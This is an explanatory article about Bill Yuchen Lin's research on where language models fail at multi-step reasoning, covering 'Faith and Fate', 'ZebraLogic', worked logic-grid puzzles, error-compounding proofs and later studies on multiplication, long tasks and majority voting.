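# Bill Yuchen Lin on the limits of language model reasoning: "Faith and Fate" and "ZebraLogic"

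## Who Bill Yuchen Lin is and what the two papers test

Bill Yuchen Lin is a computer scientist who works on language models, the neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. He co-authored two papers on where these models fail at reasoning that takes many dependent steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, although it did well on tasks that look much harder. The paper asked whether such errors are "incidental" or the sign of a more substantial limit. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of that question in newer models, using logic grid puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house and what each person drinks, drives or keeps as a pet.

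An incidental failure comes from something developers can change, such as too little practice on the task or a model that is too small, and should shrink as they change it. A lasting limit would come from the way these models work and would return at some larger problem size, however much data or computing power developers added. A fall in accuracy on longer problems is not enough to tell the two apart, because any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person, does worse when there are more steps.

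Both groups therefore needed more than scores. Dziri and colleagues trained a model on many solved problems and then inspected its intermediate steps. They used three tasks: multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two neighbours (from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5). Lin and colleagues used only the logic grid puzzles and varied the size of the model, the number of attempts and the length of the reasoning.

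Lin earned his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and, in 2022, his doctorate at the University of Southern California. *Faith and Fate* lists his affiliation as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and *ZebraLogic* lists it as the University of Washington. He has since moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. As of December 2025, his GitHub profile described him as a researcher there and an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington, though his page on the university's site still lists him at the Allen Institute. Much of his other work is also about testing models or improving their performance, including WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and SwiftSage, an agent that combines fast and slow modes of thinking.

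Lin is the first of seven authors on *ZebraLogic*. *Faith and Fate* has sixteen authors, and he is marked as one of three second co-authors, after the first co-authors Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and Melanie Sclar. That paper does not list individual contributions, so its findings should be credited to the whole group.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. In "greedy decoding", the software always picks the most probable token. Lin and colleagues used this method for every model except OpenAI's o1. The software can also pick at random according to the probabilities, so the same question may get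 different answers on different attempts.

With this procedure, a model working on a long problem cannot delete anything it has written. A wrong number stays in the text on which every later token depends, although the model can write a correction afterward. The network also does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once has little room for intermediate results.

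A *scratchpad* provides that room: it is the working, written out before the answer. Each step is easy if the earlier ones are right. In the scratchpad that Dziri and colleagues give for 35 × 90, the first step multiplies 35 by 0. The next multiplies 5 by 9 to get 45, writes down the 5 and carries the 4. Then 3 times 9 plus the carried 4 makes 31, which gives 315, and shifting that one place to the left gives 3,150.

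Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on examples of one task. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers, and in separate runs on problems with full scratchpads. They then tested it *out-of-distribution*, that is, on problems unlike the training examples, usually because they were larger. For the puzzles, they trained on grids of up to four houses and four attributes and tested on bigger ones. Such tests help distinguish learning a method from memorising answers, because a pupil who has only memorised a table of products can't multiply numbers outside it. Dziri and colleagues suspected that models are closer to this pupil, matching fragments of solutions seen in training, and that small errors also compound.

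*Reasoning models* came later. *ZebraLogic* gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train them to write long reasoning before they answer. Unlike the scratchpads in the 2023 experiments, which followed a fixed template, this reasoning has no set form and can include false starts that the model then corrects.

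### A logic grid puzzle, step by step

Lin and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a puzzle of three houses, numbered from left to right. Each house has one occupant with a name (Eric, Peter or Arnold), a favourite drink (milk, water or tea) and a hobby (photography, cooking or gardening), and no two occupants share a value. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
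3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Three values can go into three houses in 3! = 6 ways, so three attributes allow 6³ = 216 grids without the clues. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), which rules out house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. The milk drinker is therefore in house 3, and this is Eric (clue 2). The cook is in house 2 (clue 4). Arnold is not in house 1 (clue 1) and Eric is in house 3, so Arnold is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), so Peter drinks tea. The photographer is not in house 1 (clue 3) and the cook is in house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener is in house 1.

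| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

Every clue is necessary. Without clue 6, for instance, Eric could also live in house 2. Lin and colleagues translate the clues into formulas over variables x(a, k), the value of attribute a in house k. Clue 4 becomes the formula that, for every house k except the last, if x(Hobby, k) is cooking, then x(Drink, k+1) is milk. This formula does not cover a cook in the last house. Excluding that case takes a separate, unwritten rule that people apply without noticing, which is that the last house has no house to its right. Without this rule, Eric could live in house 1 and drink milk while the cook lived in house 3.

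The solution above uses only *forward deduction*, which Lin and colleagues call forward chaining. Each step adds a fact that is certain, so no step needs undoing.

The other way to proceed is *backtracking*. The solver makes an assumption, follows its consequences until they contradict a clue, then withdraws it and everything that rested on it. In the same puzzle, the solver might assume that Peter lives in house 2. Arnold cannot be in house 1, so he is in house 3, and Eric is in house 1 with the milk. That leaves no house to the left for the cook, so the solver withdraws the assumption and the placements of Arnold and Eric. Putting Peter in house 3 fails in the same way, so he must be in house 1.

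The detour is optional here, but it may be necessary in larger puzzles, because many clues barely narrow down where anyone lives. "A is somewhere to the left of B" leaves three placements for the pair in a row of three houses and fifteen in a row of six. With enough clues of this kind, a solver can reach a point where none of them fills a single cell, and it has to try a placement and see whether it leads to a contradiction. A language model has to do this in its text, because it cannot erase anything. It has to write down the supposition, the contradiction, and the return to the earlier position, and then keep the abandoned facts out of its later steps.

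The two methods are less distinct than they look, as a sample puzzle in *Faith and Fate* shows. Arnold is in house 3, Eric is the basketball fan, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan are neighbours. The scratchpad combines these facts in one step and puts Eric in house 1. It leaves out the reason, which takes a little trial and error. If Eric were in house 2, the tennis and soccer fans would be in houses 1 and 3, so they wouldn't be neighbours. The solver that produced these scratchpads looks for the smallest set of clues that fills some cell and records what follows from them. Fine-tuning on these scratchpads gives a model the results of a search but little of the search itself, which may limit what the scratchpad experiments can show about puzzles.

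### From the 2023 puzzles to Lin's 2024 post

Very similar programs generate the puzzles in the two papers. Each program randomly fills a grid that always includes names as an attribute, lists the clues that are true of the grid, and then removes clues as long as the solution stays unique. The clue types also largely overlap. For the main experiments in *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues used four: a person is in a given house, two values share a house, one is directly left of another, and two are side by side. They kept harder types, such as "not at", "somewhere to the left of" and "two houses between", for auxiliary experiments. *ZebraLogic* includes all of these in its standard set.

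The resemblance makes *ZebraLogic* look like a continuation of *Faith and Fate*, and Lin cited the earlier paper when he introduced the benchmark in a July 2024 post on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The resemblance does not show that he wrote the 2023 generator. Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi also co-wrote both papers.

In the post, Lin wrote that language models were "still weak" at this kind of reasoning. The best model he tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 33.4% of the 1,000 puzzles and 12.4% of the hard ones. Models with 7 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved fewer than 1% of the hard ones.

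The threshold for "hard" was low, but it is unclear exactly how low. In a draft of the post on GitHub, Lin counted every puzzle of three houses by three attributes or larger as hard, which would include the one worked above. But the same draft also puts the cut-off at a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the whole grid, which would make a three-by-three grid easy, since the chance of guessing it is one in 216. Under either definition, most of the hard puzzles are much larger than the worked example, since the set includes puzzles of up to six houses by six attributes.

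Lin concluded from these scores that models still lacked several abilities that complex logical reasoning commonly requires, and he named counterfactual thinking, reflective reasoning, structured memorization and compositional generalization. He did not define them, but each has a fairly plain counterpart in puzzle solving: supposing that Peter lives in house 2, noticing that this has led to a contradiction, keeping track of which cells are certain, and combining familiar kinds of clue in a grid larger than any seen before. The list is convincing as a description of what a solver needs, but the evidence doesn't establish that the models failed because they lacked these abilities. The post reports how many puzzles each model solved, but no experiment that separates one ability from another. Lin included studying how models reason correctly and incorrectly among his plans for future work.

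Lin also timed himself. A two-by-two puzzle took him about 15 seconds on average, a three-by-three about a minute and a half, and a four-by-four between 10 and 15 minutes. These times come from one person, with no error rate, and Lin warned that human performance is hard to define. Still, going from nine cells to sixteen made the puzzle take him roughly seven to ten times as long. A person limited to a minute and a half per puzzle would probably also become much less accurate as the grids grew, but people wouldn't take that as a lasting limit on human reasoning.

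Less than two months after the post, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which does spend longer on harder puzzles. Lin next addressed the subject in detail in *ZebraLogic*. He and his co-authors attribute part of the shortfall to models using too little computation when answering, and they recommend training models to reason explicitly, step by step. But they also write in the abstract of "inherent constraints" in current models, because accuracy still drops on the largest puzzles even with more computation.

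## The claim that models match fragments of past solutions

To state their claim about how models get some multi-step problems right, Dziri and colleagues draw a problem's solution as a *computation graph*, a diagram with a node for every value an algorithm computes and arrows into each node from the values that produced it. Their example is 7 × 49 by long multiplication. The graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which leads to two more nodes, the 3 to write down and the 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

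Drawn this way, the graph has nine nodes. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from a starting digit, which is four (from 9 to 63, 6, 34 and 343). Its *width* is meant to measure how many values a solver must hold at once. The formal definition is a little odd. It takes each node's shortest distance from a starting node and picks the most common distance, although the stated purpose calls for the number of nodes at that distance. A simpler measure, average parallelism, divides the number of nodes by the depth, here 9/4 = 2.25. Longer multiplications have deeper and wider graphs.

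The *full computation* of a node is the node together with everything upstream of it. For the 34 in 7 × 49, that is every node except the 3 and the 343. The solution to 7 × 249 has the same steps up to 34. The remaining steps are to write the 4, carry the 3 and add it to 14, which makes the answer 1,743. A model that saw 7 × 49 in training has therefore seen the full computation of the 34 in 7 × 249, even if it has never seen 1,743.

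*Linearized subgraph matching* is the hypothesis that transformers, the network design behind GPT-4 and most other language models, answer by recalling fragments of past solutions and combining them. It is called "linearized" because the model processes text rather than a graph, with each value written after the ones it depends on, as in a scratchpad.

A model that had memorised whole answers could produce 343 but not 1,743. A model that had learned long multiplication could produce both, and could also compute 7 × 123,456. A model that matches fragments should do well on new problems built from familiar pieces and badly on problems with unfamiliar ones. But matching very short fragments is also part of the algorithm, since long multiplication consists largely of looking up the hundred products of two digits, which schoolchildren memorise, and chaining the results. The hypothesis is therefore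 distinctive only in its claims about longer fragments and about whether a model can chain short ones to any length.

### The 2023 experiments

Each of the three tasks has its own kind of graph. For the logic grid puzzles, the starting nodes are the clues and each later node is a partly filled grid. The number-picking task is a *dynamic programming* problem, which means a solver can build the answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem. The solver works from right to left through the list. At each position, the best sum from there onward is the largest of three numbers: zero, the best sum from the next position (skipping this number), and this number plus the best sum from two positions on (taking it). For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best sums from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and the 8 comes from taking 3 and 5.

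Without training on the tasks, the models of early 2023 were near-perfect on the smallest problems and had near-zero accuracy on the largest. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right, close to GPT-4's 59%. Putting a few worked scratchpads in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but it still fell to zero as the problems grew.

The group then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 142,000 number lists, 41,000 puzzles and the 1.8 million multiplication problems. (An appendix swaps the first two figures, but 142,000 is 80% of the 177,155 possible lists of up to five numbers between −5 and 5, which fits the way the group split its data.) The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones, such as lists of six to ten numbers. Training on scratchpads produced the same pattern.

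Further runs addressed two objections. The first was that the models might need more training, since networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called *grokking*. The group therefore kept training on multiplication for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. Accuracy on larger products did not improve, and a similar run with scratchpads did not help either. The second objection was that GPT-3 processes numbers in chunks of several digits, which might hide the structure of the problem. The group trained GPT-2 XL, an older, smaller network, from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit. It could not even multiply two three-digit numbers, which was within its training range.

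Failure on larger problems has many possible causes, so the claim that models match fragments of past solutions depends on the group's analysis of what the models wrote.

### The evidence for matching

For the most direct evidence, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computation for each node in the graph that a model wrote out appeared in the training data. On average, computations from problems the model solved correctly appeared significantly more often than those from problems it got wrong. They concluded that pattern matching, rather than general reasoning, "may be the cause" of correct answers. They report this comparison for multiplication and dynamic programming but not for the puzzles, so the hypothesis has the least support on the task that Lin went on to study.

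The count itself has a problem because, as the paper defines it, it covers the graph the model produced, including any mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, that fragment cannot appear in the training data, because the training solutions are correct. Wrong answers usually contain wrong steps, so they will tend to match less often however the model works. Even a solver that had learned long multiplication but slipped at random would match more often on its right answers than on its wrong ones. Problem size may widen this gap, since short problems are easier and consist of fragments that recur in many longer ones. The group also acknowledged a more general limit, which is that OpenAI gave them no access to the models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it works, so they could establish only a correlation between what a model wrote and what came before it.

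They also sorted the nodes of each written solution into four categories. In terms of 7 × 49:

- A node is fully correct if it and everything upstream are right.
- A local error is a wrong result from right inputs, such as 7 × 9 = 62.
- A propagation error is a right calculation on a wrong input. If the model has carried 5 instead of 6, then 28 + 5 = 33 is a propagation error.
- A restoration error is a right value from a wrong calculation, such as 28 + 5 = 34.

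Nearly all nodes in the early layers were fully correct, but the share dropped toward zero in the deeper ones. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. The group concluded that models can do single steps, perhaps from memory, but cannot combine them. This pattern doesn't show that models cannot combine steps, because one early mistake turns every step that depends on it into a propagation error. Propagation errors will therefore outnumber local errors for any solver that makes occasional mistakes and then continues correctly. If anything, a propagation error is a small piece of evidence for rule-following, because the model has applied the right operation to an incorrect input.

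Restoration errors are more suspicious, and they were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task. Multiplication had few, but 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit products, a size outside the scratchpad training, came with at least one error in the working. Something other than the written steps must have produced many of those answers. The group suggests that the models had seen these products in their general training data, with the answers but without the working. This would be memorisation of whole answers rather than matching of fragments. The network might also have worked out part of the answer internally while writing faulty steps. The 82.3% covers only correct answers, which were probably few, given how badly the model did outside its training range. The scoring was also strict. It counted any node that does not occur in the reference solution as wrong,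 so a harmless extra step could register as an error.

The last piece of evidence concerns answers that are partly right. *Relative information gain* measures how much of the uncertainty about an output Y disappears once one knows some inputs X:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and the result runs from 0 (X gives no information about Y) to 1 (X determines Y). The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so that pair scores 1. The two first digits score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. For the second-to-last digit, the best pair of input digits scores only about 0.10. The group predicted that models would learn the strong relationships, and the models did get first and last digits right far more often than whole answers.

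Computing the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two factors is a poor example of a shortcut, since it is the first step of long multiplication. Guessing the product's first digit from the factors' first digits is a real shortcut, because the exact value can depend on carries from all the other digits. The measure shows that partly correct answers are possible without multi-step computation. This claim is narrower than subgraph matching and has held up better.

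### Can transformers learn to multiply?

The 2023 experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and failure under one training method does not show that the network is incapable of the task. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tried another method on GPT-2 Small, a network with 117 million parameters. They first trained it to write out the steps of a multiplication. Then they kept training it while removing the steps from the training examples, a few tokens at a time from the beginning. By the end, the examples contained only the question and the answer, so the network had to do the steps internally.

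| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, writing out the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, writing out steps after five examples | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

The training set for nine-digit numbers had 808,000 problems, each with nine partial products (one factor times a single digit of the other), or about 7 million in all. About 8 billion partial products of that size are possible, so the chance that training included any particular one is roughly one in a thousand, and a correct answer needs nine of them. A network that is right 99% of the time therefore cannot be recalling whole partial products. It must be assembling shorter fragments, which is close to what people mean by carrying out the algorithm.

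However, Deng and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem sizes, so their results do not contradict the finding that models fail on larger problems than they trained on. With eleven-digit numbers, the network also could not do all of the steps internally and had to keep writing some of them out.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, then examined a model's internal workings, which the 2023 group could not do. They used the same gradual removal to train a tiny two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. It reached 100% accuracy after training on 80,800 examples, about a thousandth of all such products. A transformer uses *attention* to draw on earlier positions in the text. In this one, first-layer attention picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions, and second-layer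 attention fetched the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues describe this pattern as a directed acyclic graph, the same kind of object as a computation graph. So a transformer can build a computation graph internally instead of matching pieces of old ones.

The same network with ordinary training got about 1% of answers right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. About 81% of its individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, then the third from the end, but it never learned the four in between. Relative information gain predicts this pattern, which supports the 2023 group's view that standard training settles on surface regularities. But the training caused the failure, since the two-layer network reached 99% without seeing a worked solution when Bai and colleagues added a second objective, predicting the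 running sum behind each digit.

The running-sum objective is specific to multiplication, but Deng and colleagues also used gradual removal on grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 51% of them without writing any steps, compared with 38% after training on answers only. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps, for models in general, to some changes of architecture and to lower *perplexity* in the base model (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The amount that a model can work out without writing is therefore not fixed. These results don't show how the models do it, since either a bigger stock of fragments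 or a better internal procedure could raise the scores.

### Memorising and reasoning at once

Lin returned to the question of memory in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), on which he was the sixth of nine authors. The study used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what they say about each other. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people in a puzzle, and then changed the training puzzles slightly, for instance by replacing one person's statement so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but does not solve consistently after such changes.

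The score reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. Changes to the logic lowered accuracy more than changes to the wording did, except that accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle made knights the liars. This is clear evidence of memorisation, but mostly memorisation of whole puzzles, which is cruder than matching fragments.

Yet the same models got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, including larger ones, although the gains were bigger on puzzles with up to six people. GPT-4o mini initially scored near zero on eight-person puzzles, where a random guess is right once in 256 times. After training on 10,000 of these puzzles with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new ones. The training examples therefore contained no written fragments of reasoning to match,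 though the model's general training data may have included some.

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of this skill in Llama's activations. They fitted a simple classifier to the activations, and it separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. This is weak evidence on its own, because they measured accuracy on the same 400 statements they had used to fit the classifier, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can often separate any 400 points. The evidence is stronger because the classifier did much worse on the model before fine-tuning. In another test, Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, which rules out pure recall of the answers. GPT-4o mini did not improve under those conditions, but it did when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

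The study concludes that models learn to reason as they memorise more. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2023 hypothesis that success comes from matching instead of general skill. It fits the more careful wording in the abstract of *Faith and Fate*, that models match fragments "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills". The studies also used different standards. Dziri and colleagues required full mastery at every size, while Xie and colleagues counted any improvement over the model's earlier score.

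### Larger problems than in training

None of this work overturns the finding that ordinary fine-tuning fails to carry over fully to larger problems. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) asked what multiplication itself requires. Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid of all their digit-by-digit products and trained a network of only 321 parameters to repeatedly update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied correctly in every test, up to 4,096 bits. The grid contains the digit products from the start, so the network only has to line them up and carry.

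This network is not a transformer. Wei gave small transformers the same grid and training, and they learned each step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. This resembles the 2023 finding that models can get individual steps right and still fail the whole problem. Wei attributes the failure to attention rather than to remembered fragments. Attention divides a fixed total weight among all the cells it can draw on, so a division that works on a small grid becomes noise on a large one. These transformers had only a few thousand parameters, so the same fault may not limit GPT-4.

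Falling accuracy on larger problems is therefore not enough to identify the cause. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do, and they make conflicting predictions about the same tasks as the inputs grow. A better test of fragment matching would keep problem size fixed and make certain fragments rare in training. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should drop on problems that need those fragments. Wei's account gives no reason to expect a drop unless the problems get larger.

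## Whether small errors must add up to failure

The other main argument in *Faith and Fate* is that a model will sometimes get a step wrong, whether it recalls a fragment or applies a rule, and that on a long enough problem these errors make a wrong answer almost certain. Dziri and colleagues prove two propositions, one for steps that a solver can take separately and one for steps that build on each other.

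### The two propositions

Proposition 4.1 covers tasks that use the same step n times and then combine the results. Long multiplication by an n-digit number, for example, adds up n partial products. Suppose each product is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the final addition is always right. Then all n products are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If some are wrong, the answer may still come out right because the mistakes cancel, with a probability of at most c_n. So

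accuracy ≤ (1 − ε)^n + c_n × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

In multiplication, mistakes cancel less and less often as n grows, so accuracy is at most about (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero.

Proposition 4.2 covers chains, in which each step takes the previous result as its input, as when one carries digits from right to left. Let s_n be the probability that the result is right after n steps. If the previous result was right, the next one is right with probability 1 − ε. If it was wrong, the next one is right with probability at most c, the chance of recovering. Together the two cases give

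s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − ε − c)s_(n−1) + c

with s_1 = 1 − ε. To find where this bound settles, put the same value s on both sides. Then s = (1 − ε − c)s + c, so s = c/(c + ε). The gap between the bound and this limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε − c at every step, which gives

s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)^(n−1) × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The group proves this version in the appendix. The informal statement in the main text drops the first term, which makes the formula wrong. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.09, it would put the probability of failure after a single step at 91% or more, when the true figure is 1%. The main text also says, for both propositions, that the probability of failure "decreases" exponentially with n, when it rises. Neither mistake affects the proofs.

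The table shows the highest accuracy that Proposition 4.2 allows.

| Error rate ε | Recovery rate c | 100 steps | 500 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 37% | under 1% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first and last rows have the same error rate. In the last row, a mistake goes uncorrected for about eleven steps on average, but even this slow repair keeps mistakes from accumulating. These figures are upper limits, so a real solver could do worse.

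### The premises

The limits hold ε fixed while n goes to infinity. Without recovery, any error rate above zero then eventually ruins a chain, but this may happen only at lengths far beyond any task that matters. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by solving for task length. If each step succeeds with probability p and no errors are repaired, a solver completes a task of length ln(s)/ln(p) with probability s. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

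The error rate may also change with the length of the task. In their appendix, Dziri and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in long multiplication, picking the wrong digits to multiply and multiplying them wrongly. A network can learn the hundred products of two digits perfectly, but finding the right digits may get harder as the text grows. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell faster than it would with a constant rate of independent errors. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) trace such failures to small inaccuracies in attention that accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, roughly a noise level and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it closely matches the accuracy of Gemini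 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. They present their explanation as an alternative to the idea that models cannot express compositional functions. Errors do build up in their account, but better prompts can reduce them, and Raju and Netrapalli show how to write some.

Even in multiplication, errors may not be independent. Dziri and colleagues conclude in a corollary that if a model adds perfectly but gets at least one product of an m-digit number and a single digit wrong, its accuracy tends to zero as the other factor gets longer. But suppose a model's only mistake is 23 × 7. It will almost always fail to multiply 23 by a very long number, since that number will almost certainly contain a 7. It will never fail with any of the other 89 two-digit numbers, so its accuracy levels off near 99%. The corollary does not hold here because all the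 partial products in a problem share the same two-digit factor, which confines the errors to problems with 23.

Such clustering can make a great difference. If a model errs on 10% of the steps in one problem out of ten and never errs in the others, its average error rate is 1%, yet it solves 90% of problems with 500 steps. If its errors were independent at the same average rate, it would solve fewer than 1% of them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a similar objection to a version of the argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the formula to every token a model writes. The formula is exact if errors are independent, but there is little reason to expect independence, because a transformer draws on its own earlier output at every token.

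Proposition 4.2 depends mainly on the premise that c is much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues justify this premise by treating recovery as luck. If a step has a thousand possible results and errors spread evenly over them, a solver working from a wrong input reaches the right result about ε/1,000 of the time. The ceiling is then about 0.1%, whatever the error rate. Treating recovery as luck is reasonable for a solver that sees only the last result, because it can't tell from that result alone whether it is wrong.

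A language model's input includes the question and all its earlier working, not just the last result, so a model that has carried 5 instead of 6 in 7 × 49 can multiply 7 by 9 again and correct itself. When a model checks and backtracks to find mistakes, rather than correcting them only by luck, c can exceed ε. If the solver repairs nearly every mistake at the next step, a 1% error rate gives a ceiling of about 99%, since only a mistake in the last step would remain. But the checks have to be accurate, because a solver that "corrects" right results raises ε as well as c.

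Some mistakes also have no effect on the answer, even if the solver never checks its work. In the number-picking task, a solver keeps the largest of several sums and discards the rest, so different inputs to a step can lead to the same result. The group describes all three of its tasks as "low collision", meaning that this rarely happens. But for the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, a solver that writes 1 instead of 2 for the last position still gets 5, 5, 7 and 8 for the others, and still picks 3 and 5. The proof counts this as a failure because the written work still contains the wrong sum.

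Neither proposition is specific to transformers. Dziri and colleagues note that both apply to any "high-performant estimator of reasoning tasks", which would include a careful person. The propositions therefore can't show that language models have a limit that people lack. Whether such a limit exists depends on the sizes of ε and c, which Dziri and colleagues assume in their proofs rather than measure. They limit their conclusion to transformers "out-of-the-box" and recommend adding planning modules and methods that let a model refine its answer. They also suggest using transformers for tasks that need few steps or tolerate approximate answers.

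### Long tasks without outside help

Sinha and colleagues measured how long a model can keep going when it already knows what to do. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The wide range of numbers kept the chance of returning to the right total by accident close to zero.

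Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when it had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. That is an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, much higher than on the first turn. The models made almost no errors when the team tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately. The errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

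To find out why the models did worse in later turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a run, and under their scoring one mistake fails the run. It matters more for recovery, since a model whose mistakes lead to more mistakes is unlikely to recover.

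Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. The team then measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time: 120 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, close to the second row of the table above.

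Sums are an easy test because a model can add numbers in any order and in groups. The team therefore repeated the experiment with products of two-by-two matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and again found that written reasoning helped greatly. A prompt requiring models to verify the previous total at every turn helped much less. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

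### A million steps by majority

Voting reduces ε instead of raising c. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) before their success rate collapsed.

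The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and called it separately for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move with the resulting position. A program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because the team had found that such answers were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

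Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right one then wins a vote with a margin of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives roughly a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so extra reliability takes few additional votes. A fixed ε is therefore a poor description of a system that can lower its error rate as the task grows.

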